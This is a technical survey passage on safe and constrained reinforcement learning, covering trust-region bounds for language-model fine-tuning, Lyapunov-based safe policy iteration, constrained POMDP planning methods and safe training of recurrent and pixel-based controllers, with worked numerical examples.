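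In one test, Qi and colleagues trained a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already sometimes solve. Training eventually collapsed with methods that lacked a trust region, while Qi and colleagues' method reached almost perfect scores. At most 0.5% of updates caused the collapse, those that cut the probability of a token in a low-scoring answer by more than 0.5. Training also collapsed when they measured divergence from probabilities that the training software had recomputed, instead of from the policy that had generated the text.

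Li, Liu and colleagues instead discard any response in which a single token exceeds the divergence threshold. This keeps the response out of the next gradient but does not bring the policy back inside the trust region. They state that their main guarantee requires every reachable prefix to be below the threshold. They treat the share of accepted responses as a test of that condition and recommend keeping the share above 70%. Another of their guarantees drops the condition but subtracts the share of rejected responses from the certified improvement. At 70% acceptance, this reduces the certified improvement by 0.3, where the maximum reward is 1.

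The thresholds that kept training stable were much too large for a useful cost bound. One successful run allowed a KL divergence of 0.05 at each token, which is 500 times the value in the worked example. Another allowed an average of 0.001 per token. Over 4,096 tokens this adds up to 4.1, and Pinsker's inequality then gives an upper bound on TV above 1, which is no restriction because TV never exceeds 1.

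Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, limit how much divergence can build up along a prefix. An early change affects every later token, so their method sets stricter thresholds near the start of a response. It also gives each prefix a budget: the weighted average of the TVs so far may not exceed δ_b. With the same threshold D for every token, the error bound becomes

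2T(T−1) D δ_b

This bound is δ_b/D times the classical bound, but it still grows with T². For T = 4,096 tokens, D = 0.005 and δ_b = 0.0005, it is 84, compared with 839 for the classical bound. Looser thresholds for late tokens can cancel this improvement. If the lowest weight is 0.1, the paper's general bound is ten times larger, which brings it back to 839 in this example. In the experiments, the method had the best average scores on recent mathematics competitions across several model sizes.

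A prefix budget also limits the increase in cost, although the paper does not draw this conclusion. With equal weights, the TVs along a response sum to at most about Tδ_b, and this sum bounds the increase in any cost that ranges from 0 to 1. Keeping the increase below 0.05 over 4,096 tokens would require δ_b to be about 0.000012. The budget would also have to hold for the updated model on every response that the old model can produce. Mao and colleagues' training rule does not ensure this, because it only blocks individual tokens from contributing to the gradient. All tokens share the model's parameters, so updates from other tokens can still change the probabilities at a blocked token by more than the budget allows.

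## Keeping every policy within the limit with Lyapunov functions

Trust-region bounds are loose because a new policy may visit states that the old one rarely reached. A Lyapunov function limits the cost of the agent's choices in each state separately, so the guarantee holds wherever the new policy goes. Control engineers prove that a system settles down by finding such a function, a quantity similar to energy that never increases as the system runs. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea to keep the expected cost of every policy within a limit.

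### A condition on every step

The function L gives each state a number, zero or more, that caps the expected cost still to come. At the starting state, L may be at most d. In every state s, the policy π must satisfy

Σ_a π(a | s) [ c(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) L(s′) ] ≤ L(s)

The expected cost of one step plus the discounted cap at the next state may therefore not exceed the current cap.

Any policy that satisfies this condition in every state meets the limit, by a short induction. Applying the condition at the start, then at the second state, and so on for n steps gives

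E[ c_0 + γc_1 + … + γ^(n−1) c_{n−1} ] + γ^n E[L(s_n)] ≤ L(s_0) ≤ d

Since L is never negative, the expected cost of the first n steps is at most d. This holds for every n, so V_c(π) ≤ d, however much the new policy differs from the old one.

To construct L, Chow and colleagues start from a baseline policy π_B that meets the limit. The baseline's expected future cost satisfies the condition with equality, but using it as L would leave no room for extra cost. They add an allowance α(s) to the cost in each state and define L as the baseline's expected total of future costs and allowances.

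A constant allowance α raises L by α/(1 − γ) everywhere. L must not exceed d at the start, so the largest constant allowance is

α = (1 − γ)(d − V_c(π_B))

With a limit of 1, a baseline cost of 0.6 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 per step. The condition then simplifies to

Σ_a π(a | s) A_c(s, a) ≤ 0.04

where A_c is the cost advantage under the baseline. Adding 0.04 at every discounted step gives 0.04/0.1 = 0.4, which is exactly the spare budget.

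### Sharing out the spare budget

A constant allowance can waste budget in states where no action is costly. In the two-fork example, the robot incurs a cost only if it turns left both times. Each left turn now earns a reward of 1, the limit on expected cost is 0.05, and the robot remembers its first turn. The baseline turns left with probability 0.1 at each fork, so its expected cost is 0.01. This leaves a spare budget of 0.04, or 0.02 per fork.

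Chow and colleagues also consider allowances that differ between states. They maximize the sum of the allowances within the spare budget, which puts the entire budget on the state that the baseline visits least. Here, that state is the second fork after a left turn. The baseline reaches it with probability 0.1, so the allowance there is 0.04/0.1 = 0.4.

| Allowance | Left at first fork | Left again at second fork | Expected cost | Expected reward |
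|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 0.02 at each fork | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.036 | 1.036 |
| 0.4 at the rarest state | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

In both improved policies, the robot always turns left at the second fork if it turned right at the first, because this uses none of the budget. Putting the whole budget on the rarest state earns the most reward possible within the limit, but it also makes that state the most dangerous, since the limit still applies only to the average.

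The same approach can limit the probability of ever entering a hazardous region. Chow and colleagues add one bit to the state that records whether the agent has entered the region, and assign a cost only to the first entry. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications* (Huh and Yang, 2020) also uses a Lyapunov function to enforce limits on probability. Its method produces a series of safe policies that gradually expand the set of states from which the agent can operate safely.

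### Safe policy iteration

Safe policy iteration repeats two steps. It first computes L from the current policy. Then, in every state, it chooses the action probabilities with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy the condition, assuming the agent follows the old policy afterwards. The resulting policy becomes the next baseline. In the fork example, a second round with constant allowances raises the cost from 0.036 to about 0.046.

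If the first policy meets the limit, so does every later one, and expected reward never falls. Chow and colleagues also prove that the policies converge if both optimisation steps include a term that makes their solutions unique. A related method, safe value iteration, updates its reward estimates one step at a time instead of fully evaluating each policy. It also guarantees that every policy meets the limit if the first one does.

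Neither method is certain to find the best policy. Once a policy uses its whole budget, the allowance is zero and the agent cannot accept more cost in one state in exchange for less in another. A robot that uses its whole budget on a shortcut with a reward of 1 may therefore never switch to one with a reward of 2.

Chow and colleagues prove that the permitted set contains an optimal policy if the baseline is close enough to one and L uses a particular allowance based on the distance between them. In the discounted version, with costs of at most 1, the condition is

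2 TV(s) / (1 − γ) ≤ min{ (1 − γ)(d − V_c(π_B)), (1 − (1 − γ)D) / (1 + (1 − γ)D) } in every state s

TV(s) is the total variation distance between the baseline's action probabilities and the optimal policy's, and D is the highest expected cost that any policy can incur from any state. In the example with an allowance of 0.04, the first term limits the distance to at most 0.002. If some policy can incur a cost of 1 at every step, D is 10 and the second term is zero, so the condition holds only if the baseline is already optimal. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the method can still do well when it doesn't hold.

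### Carrying the proof to histories

The induction never uses the number of states or the length of their description. On the history-state CMDP, it holds unchanged with L(h) in place of L(s):

Σ_a π(a | h) [ c_H(h, a) + γ Σ_o Pr(o | h, a) L(h, a, o) ] ≤ L(h)

where (h, a, o) is the history h followed by action a and observation o. The guarantee therefore covers window, recurrent and transformer policies, provided that the condition holds after every history they can reach.

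The condition averages L over the next observation, so L can be high after a rare warning if it is low after other observations. The corridor robot discussed under average limits can therefore still enter the corridor every time it sees people. Keeping the expected cost low after every history requires the stricter recursive constraint of Ho and colleagues.

The rule that puts the whole budget on the rarest state fails when histories take the place of states. In an endless process, some histories have frequencies arbitrarily close to zero, so the sum of the allowances has no maximum, though a constant allowance still works.

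An operator can check the condition only at sampled histories, and a network can violate it at others. L also has to be learned. If each predicted cost Q(h, a) is wrong by at most e, the check on the new policy's extra cost can be wrong by up to 2e times the total variation distance between the two policies at that history. At γ = 0.99, where a cost return can reach 100, a breach of 0.14 per step can go undetected with e = 1 and a distance of 0.07. The baseline's cost can also be measured wrongly. If its true cost in the earlier example is 0.7 instead of the measured 0.6, an allowance of 0.04 permits a total cost of 1.1.

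### The price of a small breach

Suppose the left side of the condition exceeds L(h) by at most η after every history. Each step of the induction adds its own discounted breach, so

V_c(π) ≤ d + η + γη + γ²η + … = d + η/(1 − γ)

A breach of 0.01 per step at γ = 0.99 therefore allows an extra cost of 1. The breach of 0.14 from inaccurate predictions allows an extra cost of 14. Without discounting, a breach of 0.01 at each of 4,096 tokens allows an extra cost of 41.

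If the breach η(h) varies between histories, the same sum gives

V_c(π) ≤ d + (1/(1 − γ)) Σ_h μ(h) η(h)

where μ(h) is the new policy's discounted frequency of history h. A breach of 1 at histories with a total frequency of 1% costs as much as 0.01 everywhere. Data from the old policy may not show how often such histories will occur. Running the new policy would show it, but would also let the operator measure the cost directly, without L.

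### Merged histories can hide a violation

Suppose a robot chooses between a busy hall and a quiet hall, then reaches a corridor entrance. Entering the corridor incurs a cost of 1 after the busy hall and 0 after the quiet one. The robot's memory vector is the same in both cases. The baseline policy takes the busy hall one time in ten and always enters the corridor, so its expected cost meets a limit of 0.1.

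In the baseline's data, entering has an average cost of 0.1. Setting L to 0.1 at the start and at the entrance seems to satisfy the condition, and the choice of hall appears to make no difference. A new policy that always takes the busy hall therefore passes the check, although its cost is 1. With full histories, L would have to be at least 1 after the busy hall, and that policy would fail the check.

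An operator can instead apply the condition to windows, using the window model of Zaccaria and colleagues. If filter stability holds, the real cost is at most the training limit plus their model error δ(l). The paper does not discuss Lyapunov functions, so this guarantee is an inference from its results.

### Experiments on grids and robots

Chow and colleagues tested the method on a 25-by-25 grid where a robot had to reach a destination while crossing at most five obstacles on average. Of the robot's moves, 5% went in a random direction. With a known model, safe policy iteration stayed within the limit and earned good rewards at every obstacle density from 0 to 50%. Safe value iteration also met the limit, but numerical problems reduced its reward on dense maps. A multiplier method came close to the best reward on most maps but began to exceed the limit as density grew.

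On a 60-by-60 grid, safe policy iteration took about 60 rounds of 25 seconds each, or 25 minutes. Safe value iteration took about 200 rounds of the same length, or about 83 minutes. Solving the full linear program took over 9,500 seconds, more than two and a half hours, but guaranteed an optimal policy.

When the agents learned without a model, they started from random policies instead of a safe baseline. Once the Lyapunov-based methods found a safe policy, their later policies stayed safe in these tests. The multiplier methods were more likely to break the limit during training.

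*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to continuous actions, such as motor commands. One version adjusts the network's weights and replaces the condition in every state with an average over sampled states. The paper shows that this averaged condition is essentially the constraint used in constrained policy optimization. This version loses the main advantage of a Lyapunov function, because a low average does not rule out a large breach in one state.

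A second version corrects each action before the robot takes it. Suppose the baseline speed is 0, each unit of speed adds 0.1 to the predicted cost, and the allowance is 0.04. If the network proposes a speed of 1, the correction lowers it to 0.4. The paper's printed formula has the wrong sign and would raise the speed to 1.6, doubling the excess cost. The correction also applies in states that training never visited, but it is only as reliable as the cost predictions in those states.

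In simulated running and collecting tasks, both versions quickly brought cost below the limit, while the multiplier method's cost fluctuated around it. In one task, a running robot could exceed a set speed for at most 50 of the 200 steps in an episode. In another task, the multiplier method earned much more reward but broke the limit more often.

Results were worse on a navigation task in which the robot observed only its goal's relative position and noisy distance readings up to 5 metres away. Every method ended above the collision limit. The paper attributes this to approximation errors, randomness and an overly strict limit. The robot also had no memory of the building, so its readings were not a Markov state and the theorem did not apply. A policy trained this way later drove a real robot 500 metres through an office, avoiding people and obstacles.

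### Adding memory

Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021) added a transformer memory to the method in *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning*. A group of networks predicts the probability of a violation, and the agent favours actions with low predicted risk. On fully observed grids, this agent stayed within limits of 1 and 5 from the early episodes, while the original learning method became safe only near the end of training. Jeddi and colleagues also report improvements on partially observed grids. However, their Lyapunov condition applies to the transformer's output vector, so the proof holds for this agent only if that vector is a Markov state.

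Control theorists avoid this assumption by certifying the physical system and the controller's memory together. *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes such a certificate for recurrent controllers, based on a 2022 method by Gu and colleagues. The certificate uses a quadratic Lyapunov function and matrix inequalities that cover all states at once, so the guarantee does not depend on samples even if training uses them. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) uses neural-network verification tools to certify controllers that see only sensor outputs. Both papers prove that a system returns to a stable point, not that its expected cost stays within a limit, and both rely on a model of the system.

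Barrier functions, which certify that a system stays out of unsafe states, are closer to a safety constraint. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) combines a barrier function with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past prediction errors into a margin with a stated confidence. The combined method guarantees with high probability that the true state stays safe over a finite time, and the paper demonstrates it on obstacle avoidance with noisy measurements. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) instead defines Lyapunov and barrier functions on beliefs. Its controller was safer and performed tasks better than leading constrained planners, and it ran in real time on space-robotics hardware with beliefs of more than 10,000 dimensions.

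Learned certificates give weaker guarantees. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) estimates barrier functions from sampled trajectories, so its guarantees hold only up to a stated error and confidence. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) compresses a window of recent history and uses it to predict the risk of each action. The paper presents this as a practical substitute for planning with beliefs, but the predictions do not certify safety.

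### When the baseline already breaks the limit

Lyapunov methods need a baseline policy that meets the limit before training begins, and a pretrained language model may not meet it. Suppose 5% of the model's responses are harmful and the limit is 1%. The induction applies to the baseline too, so any L that satisfies the condition for this model must be at least 0.05 at the start. A valid Lyapunov function must start at or below 0.01, so none exists for this model.

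A negative allowance, which would require the new model to reduce expected cost at every token, does not solve the problem. After a harmless prefix with no expected future cost, no token can reduce that cost further, so the condition would be impossible to satisfy even if a safe model existed.

A model that always refuses could serve as the baseline if refusals use none of the safety budget. It would leave a spare budget of 0.01, or about 0.0000024 per token over 4,096 tokens. But its data would contain no ordinary answers, so the operator would have to learn L at prefixes the baseline never reaches.

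Another option is to reduce the pretrained model's cost first. The 2019 paper by Chow and colleagues includes a recovery update that lowers cost and ignores reward whenever a policy exceeds the limit. The Lyapunov guarantee starts only once the policy is within the limit.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) uses one policy to learn and another to provide safety. The learner may be unsafe, but a backup policy takes over whenever the learner proposes an action whose cost advantage exceeds a threshold. The backup must be safe from the start of an episode but need not earn much reward. If the learner is trained to within ε of the optimum of a modified problem that penalises interventions, its probability of failure without the backup is at most the backup's plus ε. The lost reward is at most 2P/(1 − γ) + ε, where γ is the discount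 factor and P is the probability that the best policy would trigger an intervention. At γ = 0.99 and P = 0.01, the first term is 2 out of a possible return of 100. For text, a pretrained model could propose tokens with a refusal policy as the backup, but the bound on lost reward becomes infinite without discounting.

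## Planning under constraints when the hidden-state model is known

A planner computes a policy from a CPOMDP's transition and observation probabilities, rewards and costs, instead of learning one from experience. With this model, a designer can calculate a policy's expected cost without running it, and can bound the reward of every policy that meets the cost limit, including recurrent networks and transformers. Both calculations require a lot of computation when the model is large.

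### How a limit makes planning harder

Even without a constraint, planning with a hidden state is intractable when the number of steps grows with the problem. *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* (Khonji, Jasour and Williams, 2019) cites a proof that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best reward in this case. If the number of steps is fixed, an ordinary search solves the unconstrained problem in polynomial time.

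Khonji and colleagues prove that a cost limit makes even the fixed-length problem NP-hard, including when there are only two steps and the state is visible. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to find the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Suppose an agent sees one of three items, each equally likely, and takes it or leaves it. The items have values 7, 5 and 5 and weights 6, 5 and 5, and the expected weight may not exceed 10/3. A deterministic plan is a list of items to take, with a total weight of at most 10. The best list contains the two lighter items, for an expected reward of 10/3.

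The problem is hard because the plan must be deterministic. An agent that always takes the first item and takes the second 80% of the time has the same expected weight and earns 11/3. Finding this plan only requires sorting the items by value per unit of weight. More generally, when the number of steps is fixed, the linear program over histories has polynomially many unknowns, so finding the best randomised plan takes polynomial time.

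Khonji and colleagues still want deterministic plans, because users rarely trust randomness in safety-critical systems. Their algorithm meets the limit and achieves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best deterministic reward, in time polynomial in the problem size and 1/ε. It rounds the rewards so that few different totals remain, then tabulates the lowest cost of reaching each total. The table covers every sequence of actions and observations that ends in an action. With four actions and five observations, there are 1,684 such sequences for three steps and about 2.2 trillion for ten.

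### Why the best plan may be random

In an example from *Point-Based Value Iteration for Constrained POMDPs* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2011), an agent can press a button once, at a cost of 1. Pressing earns a reward of 1 if a machine, which the agent cannot observe, is still in its initial state. The machine leaves that state with probability 0.1 at each step. The discount factor is 0.9 and the cost limit is 0.95.

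Pressing immediately incurs a cost of 1, so a deterministic agent must wait one step. Its expected cost is then 0.9 and its expected reward is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An agent that presses immediately with probability 0.95, and otherwise never presses, has an expected reward of 0.95 and an expected cost of 0.95.

*Piecewise Linear Dynamic Programming for Constrained POMDPs* (Isom, Meyn and Braatz, 2008) assumed that deterministic policies were enough. It relied on a theorem about constrained problems with continuous states, since beliefs vary continuously. Kim and colleagues later pointed out that the theorem requires every single state to have zero probability. A planner starts from one known belief, and each action leads to finitely many new ones, so the theorem does not apply.

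### Dynamic programming with two values per plan

For a fixed plan, expected reward is a linear function of the belief. A planner can therefore store the plan's value as a vector with one entry per hidden state and multiply it by any belief to get the expected reward. Isom and colleagues store a second vector for cost. They build longer plans from shorter ones, working backwards from the last step. At each belief, they choose the plan with the highest expected reward among those whose cost is within the limit.

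The number of plans grows very quickly with their length, because a longer plan consists of a first action and a shorter plan to follow after each possible observation. With four actions and five observations, there are 4 one-step plans, 4,096 two-step plans and about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ three-step plans. Isom and colleagues discard plans that are not the best permitted choice at any belief. Testing each plan requires solving a mixed-integer program with a yes-or-no variable for every competing plan.

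An alarm problem illustrates the method. A process changes with probability 0.01 at each step, and the agent must raise an alarm soon after the change, with a false-alarm probability of at most 0.2. The reported policy raises the alarm when the probability that the change has happened exceeds 0.40. This policy cannot meet the false-alarm limit. The most informative observation is four times as likely after the change as before it, so one step can raise the probability from 0.40 to at most 0.73. More than a quarter of alarms must therefore be false. The calculation used only four updates, so it looked four steps ahead, which may explain the error.

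Kim and colleagues identify a further problem, that the method discards every plan whose future cost exceeds the full limit at any stage. This is stricter than limiting the expected cost from the start. Their own planner samples pairs (b, d), where b is a belief and d is the expected cost still allowed. At each pair it solves a small linear program for the best random choice among stored plans:

maximise Σ w_i (b · r_i), subject to Σ w_i (b · c_i) ≤ d

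where r_i and c_i are the reward and cost vectors of plan i, and w_i is its probability. With one limit, at most two plans need a positive probability.

After an action, the planner gives every observation the same allowance for future cost. This avoids a combinatorial explosion but can leave part of the budget unused. In the corridor with the noisy sensor, people are inside in 20% of episodes and readings are correct 80% of the time. Suppose the robot must choose between entering and the detour after one reading, with expected cost limited to 0.1. The best plan enters after every clear reading and 37.5% of warnings, and earns a reward of 0.80. With an allowance of 0.1 after either reading, the robot can still enter after every clear reading but after only 20% of warnings. This lowers its reward to 0.744 and uses only 0.072 of the budget.

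Kim and colleagues tested the planner on a flight-booking dialogue with 1,945 hidden states. The agent had to identify the origin and destination among three cities, using speech recognition that was wrong 20% of the time. A stricter limit on wrong tickets led to longer dialogues, as expected. The planner used only 50 sampled pairs. They acknowledge that the planner's policies can exceed the limit because it computes the stored costs only from sampled beliefs.

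### A linear program over selected beliefs

A CPOMDP with finitely many reachable beliefs can be written as a linear program over those beliefs. *Approximate Linear Programming for Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Poupart, Malhotra and colleagues, 2015) extends this to larger problems by choosing a finite set of beliefs. When an observation leads to a belief outside the set, the method replaces it with a weighted average of beliefs inside the set.

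This replacement in effect gives the agent information it doesn't have. Suppose a robot reaches a corridor door believing that people are inside with probability 0.5, but the set contains only "certainly people" and "certainly empty". In the program, the robot acts as if it will learn which is true. With a limit of 0.1, it can then enter whenever the corridor is empty and one time in five when it is not, for a reward of 0.6. Without that information, the best permitted reward is 0.2. The program's reward is therefore an upper bound on the best possible reward, as Poupart and colleagues prove in general.

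The predicted cost has no such guarantee and can be too high or too low. The real robot must choose between the two beliefs by flipping a coin, which gives it no information about the corridor. It enters 60% of the time and has an expected cost of 0.3, three times the limit. Poupart and colleagues therefore compute the policy's real cost, and if it is too high, they lower the limit in the program and solve it again. In this example, even a limit of 0 leaves a real cost of 0.25, so the program needs a larger set of beliefs.

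Their iterative algorithm adds beliefs until the policy's real reward is close to the upper bound. The printed stopping rule compares only rewards, so it would accept the robot's policy, whose real reward is also 0.6, even though that policy breaks the limit. A policy's real reward is a lower bound on the best permitted reward only if the policy's real cost meets the limit.

### Calculating a controller's exact cost

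The program produces a finite-state controller, a policy whose memory is always at one of finitely many nodes. Each node n has action probabilities π(a | n), and q(n′ | n, a, o) is the probability of moving to node n′ after action a and observation o. Let y(n, s) be the expected discounted number of steps at node n with hidden state s. Then

y(n′, s′) = β(n′, s′) + γ Σ y(n, s) π(a | n) P(s′ | s, a) O(o | s′) q(n′ | n, a, o)

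V_c = Σ y(n, s) π(a | n) c(s, a)

where β is the distribution of starting nodes and states. The first line gives one linear equation for each pair of node and state. Solving them gives the exact expected cost under the model, including costs from events too rare to appear in a sample.

For example, suppose the corridor robot may keep waiting for new readings and enters at the first clear one. If people are inside, its expected cost x at γ = 0.9 satisfies

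x = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9x, so x = 0.714

People are inside one time in five, so the overall cost is 0.143. Entering only if the first reading is clear, and otherwise taking the detour, reduces the cost to 0.04. Waiting is riskier, though it looks cautious, because each extra reading is another chance for a sensor error.

Window policies are finite-state controllers with one node for each window. The grid robot with l = 2 has 2,105 windows and 49 cells, so computing its cost requires solving 103,145 equations, most of whose coefficients are zero. An operator can solve them by starting from y = 0 and repeatedly applying the first formula. If costs lie between 0 and 1, the computed cost after k passes is too low by at most γ^k/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, 110 passes bring this error below 0.0001.

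Poupart and colleagues compared their program with the point-based planner on nine problems. The time limit was 1,000 seconds, but some final iterations ran past it. The table shows five of the nine problems.

| Problem (hidden states) | Limit | Point-based planner: reward / cost / seconds | Linear program: reward / cost / seconds | Upper bound on reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change detection (3) | 0.2 | −0.402 / 0.203 / 1,002 | −0.427 / 0.200 / 2.1 | −0.427 |
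| Flight booking (1,945) | 0.2 | −2.81 / 0.198 / 1,263 | −2.51 / 0.200 / 1,123 | −2.51 |
| iff (104) | 4 | −5.03 / 4.01 / 1,000 | 2.87 / 3.99 / 959 | 9.93 |
| tiger-grid (36) | 18 | none within the limit / 1,003 | 0.00 / 17.8 / 1,019 | 2.49 |
| machine (256) | 9 | none within the limit / 1,000 | 58.9 / 7.73 / 1,154 | 65.0 |

In the first two problems, the reward equals the upper bound, so the controller is optimal to the reported precision. The point-based planner's higher reward on change detection is within its sampling error. The planner found no policy within the limit on five of the nine problems.

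### Building a mixture one policy at a time

Column generation avoids a large optimization problem over beliefs by solving a series of unconstrained problems. *Column Generation Algorithms for Constrained POMDPs* (Walraven and Spaan, 2018) describes a method that keeps a short list of policies with known rewards and costs. A small linear program finds the best mixture of these policies within the cost limit, along with the limit's multiplier λ. An ordinary planner then finds the best policy for the reward r − λc, which is added to the list. These steps repeat until λ stops changing.

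Each round also gives an upper bound. No policy or mixture that meets the limit can earn more than

λd + max over π of [V_r(π) − λV_c(π)]

On the corridor problem with one reading and a limit of 0.1, the method finishes in three rounds.

| Policies on the list | Best reward from a mixture | λ | Best policy for r − λc | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always detour | 0 | 0 | Always enter | 1 |
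| The above and "always enter" | 0.50 | 5 | Enter only after a clear reading | 0.98 |
| All three | 0.80 | 2 | No improvement | 0.80 |

Under the final mixture, the agent picks the policy "always enter" with probability 0.375 and otherwise enters only after a clear reading. The method also works for several agents that share a limit but otherwise act independently. Walraven and Spaan prove that at most one agent needs to randomise between policies.

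Solving each unconstrained problem exactly would take too long, so Walraven and Spaan use an approximate planner with a time limit. They convert its result into a finite-state controller and calculate the controller's exact reward and cost. The approximation can miss better policies, but it does not cause errors in the mixture's calculated cost. The upper bound stays valid because the planner also gives an upper bound for each unconstrained problem.

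In tests with a ten-step horizon, column generation and the linear program over beliefs both solved small navigation problems optimally in under a second. On Hallway, a larger problem which allowed at most four moves on average, column generation found a policy with a reward of 240 in 1,025 seconds, while the linear program took 2,097 seconds to find one with a reward of 89. Column generation's upper bound on the reward was 102 higher than the reward it achieved, so much better policies might exist.

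In another test, column generation planned 24 steps of maintenance for six bridges with a shared budget of 572. It took 1,451 seconds and achieved a reward of 45,705, within 69 of its upper bound. Expected spending equalled the budget, but spending in individual runs had a standard deviation of 82.

### Tree search with one multiplier

Tree search plans during operation and considers only histories that can follow the current one. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*, need only a simulator that generates random outcomes, so they do not have to list the model's probabilities. Each simulation starts from a hidden state drawn from the current belief. At history h it picks the action with the highest score

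Q_R(h, a) − λQ_C(h, a) + κ √(ln N(h) / N(h, a))

Q_R and Q_C are the average future reward and cost in earlier simulations, and N counts visits. The last term, with weight κ, favours actions that the search has rarely tried. After each simulation, λ rises if the estimated cost at the start of the tree is above the limit and falls if that cost is below the limit.

When several actions have nearly equal scores, the agent chooses randomly among them, with probabilities that bring the expected cost to the limit. After choosing an action that had probability p, it updates the limit by subtracting the expected cost of the alternatives and dividing the remainder by p. The limit on later cost is therefore high after an unlikely, risky action.

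Lee and colleagues prove that λ approaches its correct value as the number of simulations grows without limit, if the search rebuilds the tree after each update and its estimation errors shrink fast enough. The theorem does not bound the cost after a fixed search time. In experiments, the method found the best randomised choice in a small problem. It also handled a rock-sampling task on a 15-by-15 grid and an Atari game.

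### Multipliers that depend on the history

Lee and colleagues use the same λ at every history in the tree. Stocco, Chundi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* that this makes the search myopic. Their example has a cautious plan, a risky plan that breaks the limit, and a moderate plan that starts with the same action as the risky one but satisfies the limit.

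Suppose, for illustration, that the cost limit is 1 and that the cautious plan has reward 1 and cost 0, the moderate plan reward 3 and cost 1, and the risky plan reward 10 and cost 3. A search that maximises reward minus λ times cost picks the risky plan when λ is below 3 and the cautious plan when λ is above 3. No single λ makes it favour the moderate plan, but separate multipliers can. With a multiplier below 2 at the start, the first action of the moderate plan scores higher than the cautious plan, and with one above 3.5 after that action, the moderate plan scores higher than the risky one.

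Stocco and colleagues give each history its own multiplier and remaining budget. The multiplier starts at the parent history's value and rises when the estimated future cost exceeds the budget. The budget is updated like the allowance in the recursive constraint of Ho and colleagues. The score printed in their paper adds λQ_C but should subtract it, because adding it would make costly actions more attractive.

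This result is consistent with strong duality. An agent that chooses the risky plan with probability 1/3 and the cautious plan otherwise has an expected cost of 1 and an expected reward of 4, which is more than the moderate plan earns. A single multiplier, λ = 3, is correct for that mixture. The moderate plan is best only if the agent must be deterministic or the limit applies after every history, as in the recursive constraint.

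The experiments fit this reading. On a problem where an agent listens for a tiger before opening one of two doors, separate multipliers cut the share of runs that exceeded the budget from 59% to 27%, but also lowered average reward from −4.83 to −16.17. The original method already met the basic constraint, with an average cost of 0.66 against a limit of 0.9. On a navigation problem with a limit of 0.1, separate multipliers reduced violations from 10% to 2% of runs and average cost from 0.092 to 0.017, with similar rewards. They did not help on a carbon-storage problem with a limit of zero. Stocco and colleagues add that separate multipliers can take longer to converge and that the search has no safety guarantee if it stops early.

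The expected cost over a belief can also be low even when one of the possible states is dangerous. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) replaces it with the average cost over the highest-cost fraction of the belief's probability. For example, if the cost is 1 when people are present and 0 otherwise, and people are present with probability 0.1, the expected cost is 0.1, but the average over the worst fifth is 0.5. The planner has finite-time error bounds, unlike the tree search of Lee and colleagues.

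### Judging a trained policy against a plan

An operator who has a model can use it to check a trained policy. The upper bound from column generation holds for any λ and any policy, whatever its memory. If a trained policy seems to meet the limit and earn more reward than the bound, either the measurements are inaccurate or the model does not match the environment.

Letting the planner see the hidden state gives an upper bound on reward, because extra information cannot lower the best achievable reward. This bound takes less computation but is looser. For the grid robot, it is 4.16, compared with 3.43 for the planner that tracks the belief. Zaccaria and colleagues also ran the belief-tracking planner without a cost limit, which raised the reward to 3.90 with a constraint cost of 1.30. In these solutions, obeying the limit reduces the robot's reward by about 0.47, and not seeing its cell reduces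 it by 0.73. An operator could therefore gain more reward by improving the sensor than by relaxing the limit.

The exact cost check applies directly to a small window policy. For a recurrent network, an operator could group similar memory vectors into nodes and record each node's action probabilities and transitions. The equations then give the exact cost of the resulting controller, but not of the network. The operator can deploy the controller itself, or bound the network's cost by comparing the two sets of action probabilities on episodes that the controller generates. If their total variation distance averages 0.001, the network's expected cost exceeds the controller's by at most 0.1 at γ = 0.9, by the side-by-side argument used for policy updates.

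Smaller controllers make this check easier. *A Finite-State Controller Based Offline Solver for Deterministic POMDPs* (2025) describes a planner for problems where only the starting state is uncertain. On one route-finding problem, the planner took 11 seconds to find an 11-node controller that succeeded every time, while two tree-based planners produced more than 140 nodes. The planner does not enforce a cost limit, but an operator could still calculate the cost of its controllers.

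An exact calculation is only as accurate as the model. If people were in the corridor 30% of the time instead of 20%, the cost of waiting for a clear reading would be 0.214 instead of 0.143. The equations for a small controller take little computation to solve, so the operator can repeat the check for every plausible set of probabilities and use the highest cost.

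## Constrained training of recurrent and transformer controllers

Designers can calculate a policy's exact cost only if they know the transition and observation probabilities, which they rarely do for a robot that steers by camera. Instead, they train a network with memory under a cost limit, usually with a Lagrange multiplier, and then measure its cost. The learned memory is not guaranteed to be a Markov state, so theorems that assume one do not strictly apply, and the evidence that the policy stays within the limit comes from experiments.

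### Memory built from camera images

Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, trained simulated robots that receive only a 64-by-64-pixel image from an onboard camera. In six tasks from the Safety Gym benchmark, the robots had to reach goals while avoiding hazards, with a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode. The method, Safe SLAC, uses a network to update a memory vector, called the latent state, after every image and action. The network is trained to predict the next image, the reward and the cost, which encourages it to retain information about hazards in the latent state.

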